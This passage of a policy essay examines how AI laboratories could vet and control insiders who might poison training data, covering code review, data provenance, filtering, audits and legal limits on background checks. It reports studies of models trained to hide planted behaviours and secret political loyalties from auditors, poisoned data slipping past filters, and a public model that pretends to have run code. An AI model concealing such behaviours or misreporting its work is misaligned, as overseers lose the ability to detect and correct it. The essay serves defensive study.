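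The software has to enforce the review rule, since xAI had a review process in May 2025 and someone got around it. It also matters who picks the reviewer. If two of 100 engineers are conspiring and can choose their own reviewers, the rule won't stop them, but a randomly chosen reviewer would be the accomplice only one time in 99. In practice, only a handful of colleagues may understand the code well enough to review it, and even they may struggle with some changes. A reversed sign is easy to spot, but an engineer who raises the weight of certain examples from 1.0 to 1.3 can usually give a plausible reason.

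Banerjee and Aarne also want laboratories to record where their data came from, including the address and date for text from the web and the model that produced any AI-written text. Fingerprints of stored data would reveal later edits, and a cryptographic signature on each saved version of a model would make it hard to swap in another. Vendors' data would get extra scrutiny, though Banerjee and Aarne say that methods for vendors to prove their data is sound need more research. Such records may deter people who expect to be traced, but they help investigators only after someone has noticed a problem.

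A laboratory can also filter its data, and test the filter by planting bad examples that it should catch. Banerjee and Aarne show why web text is hard to protect this way. If 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor and a filter catches 99.9 percent of them, an attacker needs to publish 250,000, which is a tiny part of the text used for initial training. Filtering looks much more promising for fine-tuning, because a dataset of 100,000 examples has no room for 250,000 poisoned ones. But insiders can learn what the filter misses, and researchers have made poisoned data that got past a filter even when the filter was given a description of the attack.

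All of these safeguards slow people down. Splitting the work on filters so that no one person understands the whole pipeline makes sabotage by an insider harder, but it can also produce worse filters. Banerjee and Aarne do not show how many of their recommendations laboratories have adopted.

### Testing the finished model

If someone plants a hidden behaviour, the developer can still look for it before release. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a search succeeds. They made 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each version and then made ten guesses at its planted behaviour.

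When the investigator could only chat with the model, at least one of its guesses was right in 35.5 percent of runs. This rose to 58 percent with the best extra tool, in which another model wrote many passages for the target to continue. With that tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool gave little or no advantage on models that had learned from example conversations and had then had the stricter of two kinds of training against confessing. A dishonest contractor or engineer would most likely supply example conversations. But the investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one would probably find more.

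In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a harder case. They trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to encourage violence or sabotage that would help one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. In those conversations the models did so about 70 percent of the time. Auditors using five prompting techniques never exposed the loyalty unless they already knew which politician to ask about, and even then the highest success rate was 17 percent.

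An auditor could test a list of suspects. Testing 50 politicians in 20 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a broad search prohibitively expensive, though a large AI company could probably afford it for a short list.

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate 100 random conversations from each dataset for how worrying they looked. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When about 3 percent of the data was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations was. These samples are tiny, but a developer could have a model read all the data. A loyalty like this also seems to need many more poisoned examples than a simple trigger does. The trigger took fewer than 1,000 and the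 loyalty about 60,000, so a model checking the data would have far more to find.

The most promising new audit does not require the auditor to know what triggers a hidden behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) retrained a small part of a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour learns it more readily than a clean model. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish five models with planted behaviours from clean ones, but this method distinguished all five pairs. It also detected a public model's known habit of pretending to have run code. The auditor still has to guess what behaviour to look for, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

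Banerjee and Aarne are more hopeful about examining a model's internal workings than about questioning it. The AuditBench results are a reason for caution about that view, because the investigator did best with tools that only prompted the model.

### Where it still helps to know the person

The people who run these safeguards write the test questions, assign the raters, keep the logs or decide what the audits look for, and could tell an accomplice which questions are tests. A company has few such people, so vetting them carefully would not cost much. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes a $250 million government pilot in which some teams try to poison companies' models and others try to stop them. The plan is mostly about technical testing, but its possible later goals include background checks on laboratory and data-centre staff who work with training data, algorithms or models.

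Red-teamers are hard to check from their work alone. A laboratory could plant known faults in a model and see who reports them, but even an honest red-teamer may miss several in a row, so a small test proves little. A test with twenty planted faults would identify someone who reports nothing, but a dishonest red-teamer could report the planted faults and hide only the one real fault that matters.

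If only one expert covers a subject, nobody can outvote them. The company can pay a second expert to repeat a sample of the work, or have an AI model check it, provided the model did not learn the subject from the same expert. If the company can do neither, it is relying on the expert's honesty and has a reason to find out more about them.

The claim that no cheaper safeguard works as well as screening is therefore false for crowd raters. Random assignment and overlapping ratings do more than a background check could, as long as the vendor knows how many people are behind its accounts. For fine-tuning staff, a weaker version of the claim holds, which is that screening adds something to the other safeguards. A second engineer can approve a harmful change without understanding it, and the AuditBench investigator missed the planted behaviour in 42 percent of runs even with its best tool.

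## Matching the depth of vetting to the level of access

Even with good safeguards, a laboratory depends on the honesty of a few people, and it can vet them closely without vetting everyone that way. Suppose it employs 5,000 people, of whom 100 can change training data or reward code. Investigating the whole staff in depth at $5,000 each would cost $25 million, and a test that wrongly flags a tenth of innocent people would flag about 500 of them. Investigating only the 100 would cost $500,000 and wrongly flag about ten.

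How deep a check should go also depends on the other safeguards. Leaving aside the cost of false alarms, a check on one person is worth buying if

*p* × *s* × *u* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the person would do harm, *s* is the share of such people the check stops, *u* is the chance that every other safeguard misses the harm, *H* is the damage and *C* is the price of the check.

Suppose an engineer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sabotaging a model and causing $100 million of damage. If a background investigation stops a fifth of saboteurs and the other safeguards miss 40 percent of sabotage, the investigation prevents $8,000 of expected damage, so it is worthwhile at $5,000. If stricter code review cut the share missed to 10 percent, the expected benefit would fall to $2,000, and the check would have to cost less than that. For a crowd rater with a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing $1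 million of damage, and safeguards that miss 3 percent of it, a check that stops a fifth of saboteurs would prevent only $3 of expected damage, which doesn't justify a $50 background check.

The numbers are invented, but the formula implies that a laboratory should match the depth of vetting to what a post currently allows its holder to do, and reduce the vetting when better controls make the post less dangerous.

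### What laboratories do now

In the filing for its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also warned that foreign states and competitors could pressure staff after they joined. Identity checks can catch impostors, but no check before hiring can detect pressure that starts later. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

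Anthropic's *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025) gives more detail about vetting employees and contractors in the United States. Depending on the role, the company may confirm someone's jobs and qualifications with referees, search lists of sanctioned and politically exposed people, and run a basic criminal records check. The policy doesn't list credit reports, questions about foreign contacts or polygraphs, though the company may have added some of these in the year between the policy and the filing.

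Where the law permits, Anthropic may monitor everything staff create, send, download or store on its systems. On paper, it therefore watches their work much more closely than their private lives, which fits what is known about how companies have caught insiders.

OpenAI has put more effort into dividing up its space. It keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules, and uses turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to the Financial Times report that Constantin summarises. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. OpenAI also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, a source told Reuters in the article carried by AsiaOne. Physical barriers protect secrets, but they don't stop an engineer with authorised access from slanting training data.

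Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring more people to look for insiders and spies. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, cites figures from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs showing that Anthropic hired nine in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026, while OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000, so one investigator's annual salary can pay for 40 to 100 deep background investigations.

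Job adverts give some idea of what these investigators do. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese commentary, describes an Anthropic post for an investigator who follows up technical alerts, looks for outsiders targeting staff, and conducts sensitive interviews. OpenAI advertised for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance. In early 2024, it had advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience.

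The tools in the adverts include software that detects sensitive data leaving the company, but that software would not detect poisoned data coming in. Someone who has spent a career investigating espionage may also need an engineer's help to recognise a suspicious change to a reward calculation.

Laboratories, like vendors, would also have to protect their vetting files from theft. Huxiu reports that a security firm in Anthropic's vulnerability-testing program used an AI agent to attack outside software that Anthropic relied on. In under 12 hours, the agent reached meeting notes, employees' pay and job offers. Anthropic said the test affected a limited number of systems and did not reach model weights or code.

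### What companies publish about raters and red-teamers

There is less public information about how people outside the laboratories are vetted. Beyond Outlier's identity checks and Mercor's interviews, the main evidence is that lawsuits over Mercor's breach refer to background-check files. This suggests that Mercor checks at least some of its experts more deeply. Anthropic's privacy policy covers contractors, but people who rate answers for a vendor must rely mainly on the vendor's rules.

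When OpenAI invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it asked for relevant expertise, an interest in AI safety and no conflicts of interest. For a 2025 contest to break a model's biological safeguards, it invited red-teamers it had already vetted and asked other applicants for their affiliation and experience. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement. These requirements addressed competence and discretion, but OpenAI did not explain in the announcements what its vetting involved or mention checks on finances or foreign ties.

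### Five proposals

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a laboratory could withstand. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 5 is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Nevo, who helped devise the levels, wants a national effort to reach level 5. The levels apply to a laboratory as a whole, so someone still has to decide how closely to vet each person in it.

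A task force at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has tried to do that. It has a working group on personnel security, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sorts staff into five tiers by the sensitivity of their access. Vetting becomes stricter with each tier, according to its chapter *Security architecture*. Anyone who enters the protected areas for model weights without an escort needs vetting in proportion to that access, and people whose vetting is unfinished can work there only under extra controls.

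The chapter *Threat model* also counts a model's inputs among the assets to protect, because an attacker could use them to poison the model or plant a backdoor. A laboratory that followed this closely would put an engineer who edits training data in a high tier even if she never touched the weights. For the highest tiers, the task force is developing one vetting route that uses government investigations and another that companies could run themselves. In *Open questions*, it says it does not know whether private vetting can be good enough for level 5.

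Just Security proposes three tiers of vetting for foreign staff. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watchlists. People who query unreleased models, or test whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also answer questions about regular travel to certain countries, continuing contacts there and business ties. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face continuous vetting under guidelines adapted from SEAD-4, the directive that US agencies use to decide who may hold a security clearance.

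SEAD-4 has 13 guidelines, covering matters such as foreign influence, finances, drinking, psychological conditions, sexual behaviour and misuse of computers. Each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it.

A laboratory would need to leave out some of these guidelines. The one on allegiance assumes that the applicant owes loyalty to the United States, and the one on foreign preference treats acquiring another country's citizenship as a possible warning sign. Neither makes much sense for a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco. The guidelines on finances, outside activities and misuse of computers would be easier to apply.

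Limiting the tiers to foreign staff is a mistake if the aim is to protect a model's values, because citizens and permanent residents can poison a dataset too. The tiers would work just as well if a laboratory applied them to everyone with the same access.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from June 2026, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. Through these partnerships, the government could help vet staff, share intelligence and take part in joint red-teaming, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*. The partnerships are voluntary, so a company with poor security can decline.

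Companies may also be wary of what they get in return. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some executives complain that government help against spies is often one-sided. Waits for clearance may be getting shorter. An official at the US clearance agency described using AI to make many small decisions and pass them to a human, and the agency claims to have cut some work from months to hours (DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Faster checks would reduce the cost of keeping an engineer idle, but they wouldn't make her record a better predictor of sabotage.

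Some former officials want companies to vet people more thoroughly themselves. Michael Evanoff, once the State Department's head of diplomatic security, recommends background checks, financial checks, a review of social media and sometimes a polygraph for companies that matter to national security. *Bodyguards aren't enough* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that Evanoff, who now works for the physical security company Verkada, would repeat the financial checks after hiring. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026) draws on 27 years at the CIA to warn against the certainty polygraphs seem to offer, and the research on false alarms supports that warning.

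| Proposal | People covered | What it would check | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels | A whole laboratory | Personnel security, as one part of its defences | The laboratory |
| SL5 standard | Staff in five tiers of access | More at each tier | The laboratory, perhaps with government help |
| Just Security | Foreign staff in three tiers | Status, then foreign contacts, then SEAD-4 factors | The laboratory, perhaps on government advice |
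| Memorandum 11 | Staff of willing companies | Whatever the partners agree | The company and agencies |
| Evanoff | Staff of companies important to national security | Background, finances, social media, sometimes a polygraph | The employer |

The lowest tier in all five covers people who can access models, code or secrets. Crowd raters can't access any of these, so a vendor would have to design its own bottom tier for them.

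### What the law allows

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act matters most to the big laboratories, because most have their headquarters there. Under the act, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character must explain the inquiry in writing, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. In testimony quoted by Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, said that a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with a candidate. Just Security suggests that Congress could override the state's procedures for a few sensitive AI posts.

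The right to a copy is worth keeping because official files contain factual errors, as the appeals over access to pathogens showed, and an engineer cannot correct a report that confuses her with someone else if she never sees it. A laboratory could tell her which facts about her it relied on and still keep secret what it knows about a foreign service's methods.

Federal law rules out much of Evanoff's last suggestion. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 restricts private companies' use of polygraphs and voice-stress analysers on applicants as well as staff. The government may test some contractors' employees for counterintelligence purposes, so an engineer on a Pentagon contract might have to take a polygraph from a federal examiner, but not from her employer. California also limits credit checks to certain kinds of job, including those with access to trade secrets. That would probably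 cover the engineer but not a crowd rater.

Discrimination law limits how a laboratory may use the answers. A laboratory generally may not reject someone because of national origin, and immigration law also protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship status. Exceptions apply where another law or a government contract requires a restriction, but employers can misread them. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had turned away refugees and people with asylum by wrongly claiming that export law required it. The department dropped the case in 2025. Asking everyone in a tier the same questions about contacts and conduct is safer than asking only those with foreign names.

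American disability law makes it hard to copy the nuclear programs' medical reviews. An employer cannot require a medical examination before offering someone a job. Once the person is working, the employer can require one only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A psychological test designed to reveal a mental disorder counts as a medical examination.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation allows a private company to process criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it. It also gives extra protection to data about health and political opinions, which a review of social media can easily reveal. An employer usually cannot get around these limits by asking for consent, because a worker who fears losing a job is not free to refuse.

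Crowd raters may soon have more protection than that. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt a directive on platform work that also covers many self-employed people. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and it bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. A vendor could still compare a worker's face with her own identity document, the most important check for rented accounts.

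### Four people

A vendor needs to confirm that a crowd rater who works at home is a real person and that the same person keeps doing the work. It can match her face to her identity document when she registers and at unannounced times afterwards, and pay only into an account in her name. A paid sample task can test her competence. If her ratings look odd, a second rater can rate the same items. Looking into her debts or her relatives would add expense and very little safety.

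A person's vetting tier should change if their influence on the model does. A tax lawyer who supplies a tenth of a model's tax comparisons should have to declare any clients who would profit from particular answers, even if he works through the same platform as people with less influence.

The biosecurity red-teamer is a virologist who spends three months trying to get an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, to help make a pathogen more dangerous. She could hide a failure she finds, but she could also keep the model's answers, which gives the laboratory a reason to vet her that is unrelated to the model's values. The laboratory should confirm her qualifications, call a former supervisor, and ask about her funding and foreign contacts. It should interpret her answers with care, because co-authors in China and regular trips to conferences are normal in her field.

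None of those checks would reveal a model failure she left out of her report. Just Security recommends logging prompts to internal models and their answers, mainly to enforce export rules. A colleague or another AI model could search the same log for dangerous answers she didn't report. She could evade that review by stopping just before the model failed, so the laboratory would still want a second specialist to test the same subject independently.

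An engineer who can edit reward code belongs in the top tier. Before she gets that access, the laboratory should confirm her identity and work history, check for relevant convictions, and ask about her finances, outside jobs and foreign contacts. It can repeat the questions every year and require her to report any approach from a foreign government. Until the initial vetting is finished, she can work on code that does not affect training.

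For an employee who can edit the code, most of the protection would come from controls on her work. A randomly chosen colleague would approve her changes, the system would record them, and her permission to edit the code would end with the project. If something in her file worries an investigator, she should keep her pay and learn what the concern is while someone outside her management chain looks into it.

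The author of a model's principles has more influence over its values than any of the others, but there is less need to investigate her secretly than the engineer, because colleagues and the public can read what she writes. She should declare investments, outside work and close ties to anyone who would gain from a particular rule, as many judges and regulators have to. The laboratory should also record who proposed and approved each change to the principles, and test how the model behaves before and after it.

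The public has good reason to ask why a model treats a moral question as it does, but a security officer should not decide which moral views the author of a model's principles may hold. If she also chooses the training examples that put those principles into effect, as some authors may, she should undergo the same checks as the engineer.

### Who would vet the executives

A company could spend millions of dollars on its chief executive's security and still miss that someone close to him is suspected of working for a foreign intelligence service, because bodyguards are not there to question whom he sees.

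A company's own security staff are badly placed to investigate its executives, because they work for them. A recruiter of security chiefs quoted by Huxiu says that the chiefs have no veto and that executives do as they like. Ma reports that a former FBI counterintelligence operative told Fortune that by the time someone raises concerns, an executive may be too emotionally involved to listen. The operative recommends giving other people a way to intervene.

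The board is the obvious candidate to vet founders, if it has the power to act on what it learns. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that special shares will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely, and that with employees' support they can overrule the trust set up to help govern it. A board in that position could commission an investigation of a founder but might be unable to remove that founder.

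Government could do the vetting instead, as it already does at companies that handle classified work. The senior manager of such a company and the people who run its security and insider-threat programs must hold clearances. Applying that rule to AI laboratories would let someone outside the company decide who passes. It would also let an administration threaten the clearance of an executive who refused to give a model the political slant it wanted, and courts would be reluctant to examine the administration's reasons.

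A laboratory can rely less on vetting and monitoring its executives if it limits what they can do. A chief executive has no routine need to edit reward code or training data, so the laboratory can withhold that access and prevent him from overriding the approval rules alone. He could still order an engineer to make a change. The record should therefore show who requested the change as well as who made it, and the engineer needs a board member she can call before she complies.
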